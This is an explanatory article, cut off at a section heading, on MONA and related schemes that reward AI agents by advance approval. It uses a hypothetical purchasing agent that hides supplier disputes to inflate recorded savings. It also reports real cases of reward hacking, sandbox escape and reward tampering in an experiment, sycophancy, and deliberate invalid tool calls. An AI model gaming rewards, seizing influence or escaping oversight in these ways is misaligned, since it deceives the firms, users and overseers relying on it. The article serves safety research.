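# Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval and other ways of rewarding AI agents before outcomes are known

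## How rewarding results can teach an agent to gain influence

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a method of training AI agents that researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. An overseer, who may be a person, a team or another AI model, scores each of the agent's actions by how useful it looks in advance, and the action gets no credit for anything that happens afterwards. Approval-directed agents, process-based supervision and decoupled approval are related schemes. These methods respond to a weakness in rewarding agents for results, which is the usual way of training them. An agent can often improve its measured results by gaining influence, meaning control over people, resources or evaluations that lasts into later stages of its work. Rewarding the results then also rewards the agent for gaining influence.

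### How later rewards strengthen earlier actions

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, such as a board game, a computer or a firm's purchasing system, and chooses an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number indicating how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make some actions more likely and others less likely.

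Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a step as a stretch of activity that ends with a reward or with a response from the environment. A chatbot's step might be one reply, and a coding agent's might be one command, which ends when the output comes back. Most tasks take many steps, and what training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over all of them. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return from step 1 onwards is then

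r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 1 it counts in full. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter of an introductory course on RL, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value. Neither reason has anything to do with safety.

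Training works by sampling. To train ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, collects and rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Tasks with many steps also raise the problem of credit assignment, which is how to determine which actions to strengthen after a run goes well or badly. Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards from its own step and all later steps. It leaves out rewards from before the action, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that it should.

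This rule is crude. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), the write-up of a talk by Lee Robinson of the coding tool Cursor, notes that one run of a coding agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so a grade on the final outcome hardly shows which decision caused a failure. Averaging over enough runs solves this problem. An action that tends to come before high rewards becomes more probable, even if nobody knows why the rewards were high. This is how RL finds a chess sacrifice that brings an advantage twenty moves later. The rule will also strengthen an early action that leads to high rewards for a worse reason.

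### The purchasing agent

Suppose a firm puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing, and each task has two steps. In step 1, the agent can place the order as asked (action A), for a reward of 0, or it can route all supplier messages through itself before ordering (action B), which causes a short delay and gives a reward of −0.1. In step 2, the agent settles the bills, and its reward is the savings recorded in the firm's accounts. These are 1.0 after A and 1.6 after B. They are higher after B because suppliers who dispute a discount or a withheld payment now reach only the agent, so nobody corrects the accounts.

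| Action in step 1 | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: place the order as asked | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: route supplier messages through itself | −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

If the policy at first picks each action half the time, the average return is 1.25. B returns 0.25 more than the average and A 0.25 less, so each round of training makes B more likely. For the simplest kind of policy, in which a single adjustable number sets the probability p of choosing B, the push towards B is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.5. This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training reinforces B unless the agent never tries it. If the agent starts out trying B in only one run out of a hundred, the push is about 25 times weaker than at one in two, but still favors B.

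Discounting does little to help. With a discount factor of γ, A is worth γ and B is worth 1.6γ − 0.1, so B is worth more whenever γ is above one sixth. Few designers would choose a value that low for a task with many steps. Influence also tends to last. If the agent keeps control of the supplier mail for ten orders, and the delay occurs only once, the totals are 10.0 for A and 15.9 for B. Rewards for results favor influence over most other tricks because the agent loses reward once to gain influence, then earns extra reward from it at every later step.

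Nobody at the firm asked for B, and the reward function contains nothing about supplier mail. The agent doesn't need a prior wish for control either, because B earns a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get a higher return by setting that quantity directly, and under ordinary RL it has this incentive, at each step, over all later states and rewards. The theorem covers only what would increase the return. Whether a given agent ever finds a way to do it depends on its abilities and on what it happens to try during training.

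### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

The purchasing agent's behavior is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would reject if the designer understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Their example is a sycophantic chatbot that tells users what they would like to hear and gets high ratings for it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high return, and none of these is enough alone. B fits this second definition. Taking over the mail, on its own, only lowers the return by 0.1. Booking disputed savings without control of the mail would bring complaints, and the firm would correct the figure back to 1.0.

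The division matters because developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages it. Hacks that extend over many steps are harder to notice, partly because there are far more possible sequences than single actions to watch for. An early step can also weaken the evaluation of a later one, as B does, and a long sequence can lead the agent into situations that no human knows well. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Winning is exactly what a Go program is meant to do, so the result can show that a baffling move was good. When the score only approximates what people want, a high-scoring plan that baffles the overseer may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to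 tell which.

In episode 43 of Daniel Filan's podcast, David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said he was significantly more worried about multi-step reward hacking than the single-step kind. He expected it to be more severe and much harder to fix if developers kept training agents over long horizons, which they have. Lindner was presenting a remedy for the problem when he made this forecast.

### Training on results today

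Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that agent training now uses about a million environments and that RL takes more computing power than pre-training on text. Most of this training happens before release, on constructed tasks that have flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty, and it addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. During a freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration.

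To test what a model learns from such faults, Anthropic also deliberately trained one on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (the closed space meant to contain it) and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far. Because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, but it does link rewarding results to long sequences of harmful actions.

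Learning from results after release is a newer practice. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that developers usually release a model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its contact with users. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that ignoring the reward signal available in deployment means giving up possible performance improvements indefinitely. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives examples of this signal, such as a customer confirming that a problem is resolved, a later check passing, or a human reviewer signing off. The agents in that study keep their network weights fixed and learn through a memory. Recorded savings in purchasing would be similar feedback.

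A few companies already retrain on such signals. Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion then has a positive expected reward exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. Cursor released a new version and gathered the data for the next one every two hours or less, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

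The company then extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report modest gains, including 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and two reward hacks. At first, training discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward counted the edits it made and did not penalize it for code it didn't write. The developers caught both problems and changed the reward.

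Meta tried something similar with its chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict the hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for another. In live tests, the most heavily optimized version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and began to say goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and farewells therefore predicted hearts.

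Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. That holds for hacks that users notice and dislike. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Yet users who tried the model in tests before its release had seemed to like it. The purchasing firm would be in an even worse position, because complaints are its only sign of trouble and they go to the agent.

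A farewell, a broken tool call, an evasive question and a flattering answer are all single-step hacks. None of these accounts from live products describes a model that built up influence over several steps and used it later. The short delay between action and feedback may be part of the reason, since Composer's users typically respond within an hour. But the developers intend to use longer-term outcomes. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with users who then judge "a complete outcome rather than a single edit". Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as future targets. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible remedy for flattery, but it also gives a model more time to gain influence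 and be rewarded for it. Rewarding a model when users come back the next week could reinforce dependence as well as good service.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of language models on human ratings, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) traces the worry to training that rewards AI for high scores instead of teaching it to help. According to the summary of his views in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for known hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

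Patching keeps the reward for results and tries to measure them more accurately. The alternative is to score each action before its results are known. A purchasing manager judging B in advance would see an agent asking to take over all the supplier mail, which would cause a delay and bring no obvious benefit, and would probably score B below A. The extra 0.6 in recorded savings would not affect the score. Scoring in advance removes an uncertain amount of the reward for influence, because an agent might still earn a high score by persuading the manager that B is a good idea. It also reduces the agent's capability by an uncertain amount, because the manager will turn down some unfamiliar actions that would have worked very well.

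## Scoring actions by foresight: approval-directed agents and process-based supervision

Paul Christiano proposed choosing an agent's actions by advance judgment in 2014, about ten years before MONA. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his post on an explainer website, he imagines an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a that maximizes

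E[R(a)]

where R(a) is Hugh's considered rating of a, and E is the average over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. A goal-directed agent instead maximizes E[U(what happens after a)], where U measures how good the resulting state of the world is. Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself, because Arthur acts on a prediction. One person can therefore oversee many agents.

Researchers had already trained simple agents on human approval. In TAMER, a system that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, a person watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action it expects the person to approve of most. It doesn't add up future signals, on the theory that the person has already considered the action's later effects. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017,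 treats the feedback as a judgment of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behavior. Both teams wanted to let people teach agents quickly, whereas Christiano was thinking about agents that might become more capable than their overseers.

### Why rating actions asks less of the overseer

Giving a powerful agent a goal requires defining which futures are good. Christiano argued that an overseer who evaluated outcomes directly would need to be able in principle to judge the entire future of the universe. Rating actions is easier. A purchasing manager comparing two suppliers doesn't need to know which one will go bankrupt next year, only which looks safer on the evidence the agent has. The overseer can also improve along with the agent, since the agent can advise the overseer on ratings or help design a better overseer. For this to work, early overseers have to approve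 of more capable successors and recognize which changes are improvements.

Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent with a badly specified goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem. This comparison holds if the overseer is merely careless, but it understates the risk if the overseer has exploitable blind spots. Christiano pointed out that an agent maximizing approval might find and take actions that Hugh overrates. He suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not look for errors in the ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of the search.

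Christiano conceded that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so a chess program of this kind would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replied that the imagined Hugh can think for much longer than a real person could, and can use powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines a chess program should explore, and let the search determine the final move. If Hugh thinks in depth about each of billions of small decisions, the whole system can become much smarter than he is.

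Christiano's list of resources for the imagined Hugh includes the benefit of hindsight, which fits badly with the rest. If the purchasing manager rates the takeover of the supplier mail after seeing the inflated savings, those savings may mislead him into approving of it, just as they would wrongly raise an outcome reward.

Hindsight can also distort an honest overseer's ratings. In an example from Christiano, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can avoid this by giving the high rating to the action that is best given what Arthur knows. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets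 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected rating of driving across falls to about −0.01 and Arthur takes the detour.

In the version closest to current practice, Hugh sometimes rates Arthur's actions after the fact, and Arthur learns from these ratings to predict how Hugh would rate each action available now. Christiano expected Arthur to make no effort to manipulate the ratings, but he noted that Arthur's actions affect Hugh's later behavior. An action could still get the highest predicted rating by changing Hugh's opinion of it. Christiano would not have used this version when the stakes were high.

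Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. He thought the most important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without creating goals inside it. Arthur might need goal-directed reasoning just to predict Hugh. And if developers searched blindly through possible agents for those with high ratings, the agents they selected might pursue approval only in the situations the developers had tested. Christiano later withdrew his conclusion that such a search could not produce approval-directed agents, but he still thought this case needed work, and it is the one that most resembles training a large neural network by RL.

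### Ought's case for supervising the process

The name "process-based" comes from Ought, the research organization that built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, designers adjust every part of a system to improve a measure of its final results. At the process end, they divide the task into steps that people understand and judge whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed or fail. Stuhlmüller and Byun said that almost nothing in their post was new and gave most of the credit to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

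On capability, they argued that AI that can learn only from outcomes will become good at persuasion and engagement sooner than at long-range planning. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos, but hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades. On safety, they argued that a system can't game an outcome measure if its designers never look at outcomes. Such measures can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good, and a capable enough system will raise the measure by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work.

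Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between process-based and outcome-based supervision. A search engine might follow a human-designed procedure for judging web pages but use users' ratings to set a few numerical weights. A question-answering system might have separate, understandable stages for searching, extracting and summarizing, but learn its search queries from ratings of the final answer, as OpenAI's WebGPT did.

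Their example of a business adviser is close to the purchasing agent. The outcome-based adviser learns from business returns to favor decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. In the intermediate version, the supervisor's standards narrow the options, and then a black-box model that predicts long-term results chooses among those that look about equally good. This last step can still cause harm. A model trained on the purchasing firm's records would have learned that high savings tend to follow control of the supplier mail, so it would choose control whenever the manager saw little difference between the two actions.

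Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that training a whole system on any single metric almost always improves its performance on that metric, and that computer vision and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems might preserve their own structure, with one component rejecting any change that blurred another's role. A reader asked why the people running a system would keep such a rule under strong pressure to improve its results. The reader thought cost was more likely to keep systems modular, since a developer can reuse a general vision module in many robots. The reader's doubt looks well founded now that RL on constructed tasks takes more computing power than pre-training.

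### Karnofsky's version and Byrnes's reconstruction

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a simpler scheme in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). It doesn't require anyone to understand the system's parts. Developers would ask for a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans, and would reward the plan for making sense, but rarely or never for working. To raise its reward, the system would have to manipulate one fairly simple event, a person reading a plan and approving it, whereas under outcome rewards it could gain by manipulating anything in the world that affects the result. Karnofsky listed such systems among "limited" AI systems, which might be less useful than the most capable ones but also less dangerous.

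Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first thought the scheme was close to a shell game. People would see a tidy series of printed plans, but each plan would itself be the outcome of hidden thinking. It took a long exchange with Karnofsky to change his reading. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reconstructed the scheme as a loop:

1. The AI thinks for a limited time inside a closed environment. It may use a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send messages or talk to people.
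2. It proposes something to do in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. In a small fraction of cases, the developers freeze the process before anyone carries out the proposal, and auditors judge how reasonable it looks.
4. The developers use this judgment to update the AI, but only for what it did since the previous proposal was completed.
5. If there is no audit, a person or a simple program carries out the proposal, and the loop starts again.

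Step 4 provides most of the protection, because the training signal never passes back through a period in which the AI acted on the world and the consequences played out. If an earlier email won the AI a useful ally, the ally's help can't reinforce the habit of sending such emails. Credit does pass back through the AI's time in the closed environment of step 1, but the AI can't gain influence there unless it breaks out. The AI's thinking can be unreadable, so it could brainstorm for five hours without anyone following it. That would defeat the purpose of Ought's version, where safety depends on limiting hidden computation.

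Byrnes illustrated how strange this motivation is by asking the reader to imagine being the AI. As you write each email, you are certain that the world will end when you press "send", and that your boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. You care about the recipient's reaction only to the extent that your boss might foresee it. Even a lazy or disloyal human employee is much less shortsighted, because they expect to be at work next week.

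Byrnes concluded that the scheme solves the problem of training gradually reinforcing influence that nobody notices. He accepted that training would still favor proposals that look better than they are, and that the explanations for them could drift into disinformation wherever auditors can't check the facts. He thought this much less serious than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape. He worried more that the AI would come to care about the distant future anyway. To predict what auditors will say, it has to predict what its proposals will cause, and a preference for certain consequences could earn good scores throughout training and then lead to harm in a new situation. He also doubted that an AI trained this way could accomplish much. In 2025 he added "MONA" to the post's title because he regarded MONA as the same idea.

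Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate the user's choices or infer what the user would prefer them to do. He called them all "act-based", as a post on Arbital explains, and they all serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano hoped to build them by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which AI assistants help a person make better judgments and a new model learns to reproduce those judgments. Byrnes never believed IDA would work well. When he returned to the subject in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tried to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on IDA.

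Byrnes started from an argument by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes a person's future evaluation will manipulate the person. If the person's current self evaluates the plan instead, "brainwash the evaluator" gets a low score and the agent drops it. Byrnes saw the same pattern in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest and would enjoy the praise, but as he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh appalled by it, and this counts against it. Since people sometimes reason this way, Byrnes argued, the arrangement is compatible with general intelligence. He did not claim to know how to build it. An AI would need billions of plan evaluations, so they would have to come from a learned imitation of the overseer, which could go wrong or fail to understand a novel scientific idea.

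One reader objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for aligning AI. He wanted to find out how brains produce such motives, and for that it is enough that a few people sometimes act on them. The objection still applies to anyone who wants to use the idea to align AI. The obvious correction is to compare the overseer's forecasts with real results, but then the scores depend on outcomes again. Another reader suggested that an AI might come to seek the approval of other AIs, whose values could drift, and proposed rewarding an AI for explanations that the simulated overseer understands well enough to rerun the experiments.

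### What "process supervision" came to mean in mathematics

Most experiments on process supervision have been about mathematics, where a step is a line of a written solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model takes a question and a full solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. These experiments are about finding where a solution goes wrong and don't address whether the solver gains influence.

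In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) carried out the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted both wrong final answers and "trace errors", where the answer was right but at least one step was wrong. For example, one model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still found the correct number of face masks that a man uses in two days.

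For process feedback, the team trained the model to imitate human-written solutions, and human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions by the model. For outcome feedback, the team used only final answers. It trained some versions further with RL against a reward model. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or the reward model helped select one.

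| Training | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process feedback barely changed the number of wrong answers, but it was associated with sounder reasoning. The trace figures are noisy, since raters checked 200 problems per model and often disagreed, and the last two rows are effectively tied. The tie apparently arose because the outcome reward model learned to check the reasoning, which was easier than working out the answer. It agreed with the human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other fields. In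 arithmetic, bad steps usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction.

OpenAI repeated the comparison at a larger scale and on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. GPT-4-based models wrote the solutions, and the reward models picked the best of many attempts. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model. Because the two models had different training sets, the team also ran smaller experiments in which both kinds of model trained on the same solutions and the large process model replaced the human labelers.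 Process supervision performed better there too. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

That conclusion is narrower than it may appear. The team trained only the reward models and deliberately did no RL on the model that wrote the solutions, so no agent in the study could have learned to seek influence. The labels also drew on outcomes, because labelers saw the correct final answer and the team mostly gave them convincing solutions that had reached a wrong one. This is harmless in mathematics, where no solver can change the right answer to a problem, but it may not be for a purchasing agent, which can change the recorded savings.

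Since then, outcomes have become a standard source of step-level labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), human labels proved expensive, and the Math-Shepherd method replaced them by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and checking how often it reached the correct answer. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro is given the correct answer and labels the steps, and a smaller model learns from these labels to score other models' reasoning. Even in mathematics, such scorers typically fail to generalize to problems much harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

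Developers have also extended process reward models to agents that act in an environment. An action is rarely clearly right or wrong, so its value "must be estimated from eventual outcomes", as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts it. For the purchasing agent, this means running the rest of the task many times after each possible first action and comparing the average savings. Taking over the supplier mail would then get the higher step-level reward before any later reward is added.

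### Why advance scores can still reward influence

Suppose the firm avoids this mistake, and its manager scores each step before the agent takes it. The manager dislikes the agent taking over the mail and gives that step 0.2, compared with 0.5 for placing the order as asked. In step 2, the agent proposes how to settle the bills. If suppliers can still reach the manager, the manager has their complaints on file, doubts the proposed deductions, and gives the proposal 0.6. If the agent controls the mail, the manager sees no complaints and gives the same proposal 1.0.

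| Action in step 1 | Manager's score, step 1 | Manager's score, step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: place the order as asked | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B: route supplier messages through itself | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Ordinary RL adds up the scores and strengthens B, even though the manager judged every step in advance and marked B down. B wins whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.75. Scoring more often doesn't help, because each extra step the manager judges without hearing from suppliers can add to B's lead. Multiplying the scores would favor A here, by 0.30 to 0.20, but B would win if the manager scored its first step above 0.3. Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by the product of their step scores, which is reasonable for finding a correct proof but lets an early step benefit from whatever makes later steps look good.

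Uesato and colleagues had warned that an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate individual actions instead, the assistant may still change their preferences, but the change doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favor that action. This holds only if training doesn't credit earlier actions with the rewards for later ones. Their own RL with a process reward model met this condition because it treated every step as a separate episode. For each step, the team generated 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score, and moved on. The same rule compares 0.5 with 0.2 in the purchasing agent's step 1 and strengthens A. MONA applies this rule to agents that act in the world.

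## How MONA works: no credit for later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as replacing one source of foresight with another. Ordinary RL credits actions with later rewards, which produces "foresight-via-optimization". MONA instead relies on "foresight-via-reward", in which an overseer scores an action higher because it looks useful for later steps. Since a MONA agent gets no foresight from optimization, training rewards it for a long-term strategy only if the strategy makes sense to the overseer.

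### The two objectives

Ordinary RL looks for a policy π that picks, in each state s, the action

π(s) = argmax over a of ( r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] )

Here a is any action available in s, and "argmax" means the action that makes the expression in parentheses largest. The reward for the current step is r(s, a), and s′ is the state that follows. Its value, v(s′), is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from then on if it keeps following its policy. E averages over everything the agent can't predict, and γ is the discount factor. Later rewards affect training through the value term. A state in which the purchasing agent controls the supplier mail has a high value, so any action that leads there gets credit for it.

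Setting γ to 0 removes the value term, and the agent then maximizes r(s, a) alone. This is myopic optimization. By itself it makes a poor agent for most long tasks, because the early steps of a task often earn nothing. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

π(s) = argmax over a of ( rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) )

The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is what the environment gives for this step, the same as r above. The non-myopic approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing the action's later effects.

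In practice, the two parts of the reward are often combined. An overseer may give one score that covers both, and Farquhar and colleagues use a single reward when they train language models. If a task needs no foresight, developers can leave out the approval. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner says that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings "is basically MONA already". People rate a single reply, partly by where they expect it to lead, and the reply gets no credit for the ratings of later ones.

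An agent trained on this objective can still carry out long plans, just as language models that learn to predict one token at a time write coherent paragraphs. If a purchasing manager approves of collecting three quotes before placing an order, the agent learns to collect quotes, even though they save no money until later. Each step of a plan that the manager understands earns approval when the agent takes it. If a plan makes no sense to the manager, only the step that brings in the reward gets credit.

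### The training procedure

For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA by editing the training data and leaving the learning algorithm alone:

1. The agent works through whole tasks as usual. The purchasing agent places an order, waits for the invoices and settles the bills. The training program stores the state, action and reward at every step.
2. The program cuts each run into episodes of a single step. A purchasing run becomes two episodes. One starts with the request for an order and ends after the agent's response. The other starts with the invoices, and with the mail arranged however the agent left it.
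3. The program adds the overseer's approval to the reward of each episode, unless the environment's reward already includes it.
4. A normal policy-gradient update makes actions with above-average totals more likely and those with below-average totals less likely. Each action's total comes only from its own episode.

The update is standard, so developers can use existing software. Farquhar and colleagues ran one version using a public library's implementation of PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. The agent still goes through the later stages of its tasks, so it learns how to act in the situations its earlier actions create. But the order gets no credit for the later reward for settling the bills.

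A developer could make either step 2 or step 3 without the other. Adding advance scores without cutting the runs gives ordinary RL with step-level rewards, which can still favor taking over the supplier mail. In a discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of MONA's authors called the rule "don't propagate rewards backwards in time" the paper's primary focus. The author traced the idea to Christiano, partly by way of Jonathan Uesato, and said the paper added a more rigorous statement of the idea, a clearer account of where the safety comes from, and experiments.

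If a task has few enough states to list in a table, developers can compute the policy directly by value iteration. The table holds a value for every state, and all the values start at zero. Each pass replaces them by the rule

V(s) ← max over a of E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

where the V on the right comes from the previous pass. After one pass, the table reflects the best reward available in one step. Each further pass looks one step further ahead. For ordinary RL, the program makes as many passes as the task has steps. For MONA, it adds the approval to the reward and makes one pass.

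In the purchasing task, ordinary value iteration first computes that settling the bills yields 1.0 if suppliers can reach the firm and 1.6 if they can reach only the agent. On the second pass, it uses these values to compare the actions in step 1 and selects the takeover. With a single pass, the values of the following states are still zero during this comparison, so only the reward and the approval for step 1 count.

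### The purchasing agent under MONA

Suppose the manager scores both actions in advance. Placing the order as asked (A) is the obvious choice and gets an approval score of 0.9. Routing all supplier messages through the agent (B) seems odd but tidy, and gets 0.6. The manager hasn't noticed that B would let the agent hide disputes, and doesn't mean the lower score as a punishment. The rewards are the same as before.

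| Action in step 1 | Reward, step 1 | Approval, step 1 | MONA total | Reward, step 2 | Ordinary RL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: place the order as asked | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| B: route supplier messages through itself | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Under MONA, A scores 0.4 higher than B, so training makes B rarer however common it was at the start. Ordinary RL with the same approval scores still reinforces B, which totals 2.1 against A's 1.9, because the extra savings in step 2 outweigh the manager's lower approval. Ordinary RL favors B at any discount factor above two thirds.

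MONA reinforces B only if the manager's approval of B is more than 0.1 higher than of A. To keep B from being reinforced, it's enough that the manager sees no particular reason for it, without working out how it leads to inflated savings or even suspecting that anything is wrong. Lindner expects this to be the usual case, since the preparations for a multi-step reward hack tend to look like a strange way to do the task. A reviewer who can't say what is wrong with them will still tend to score them below a plain, useful action.

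If the manager's scores made the two totals equal, MONA would push the agent neither towards B nor away from it, and the agent's behaviour would depend on what the model tended to do before training. Filan pressed this point, and Lindner replied that he expected good actions to score somewhat higher, even with noisy scores. This seems reasonable for actions as odd as B, but less obvious for a request that any competent employee might make, such as one for access to another database.

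MONA also doesn't change the reward for step 2. If the agent already controls the mail when it settles the bills, booking a disputed discount still earns more than leaving it out, so training still reinforces the false entry. As B becomes rarer, the agent has fewer chances to learn to make such entries. But if the firm later put the agent in charge of supplier mail, the agent would have a reason to misuse that control at every settlement. MONA removes only the reward for seizing control of the mail, so the firm would need a better measure of savings to stop rewarding false entries.

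### What the agent has an incentive to control

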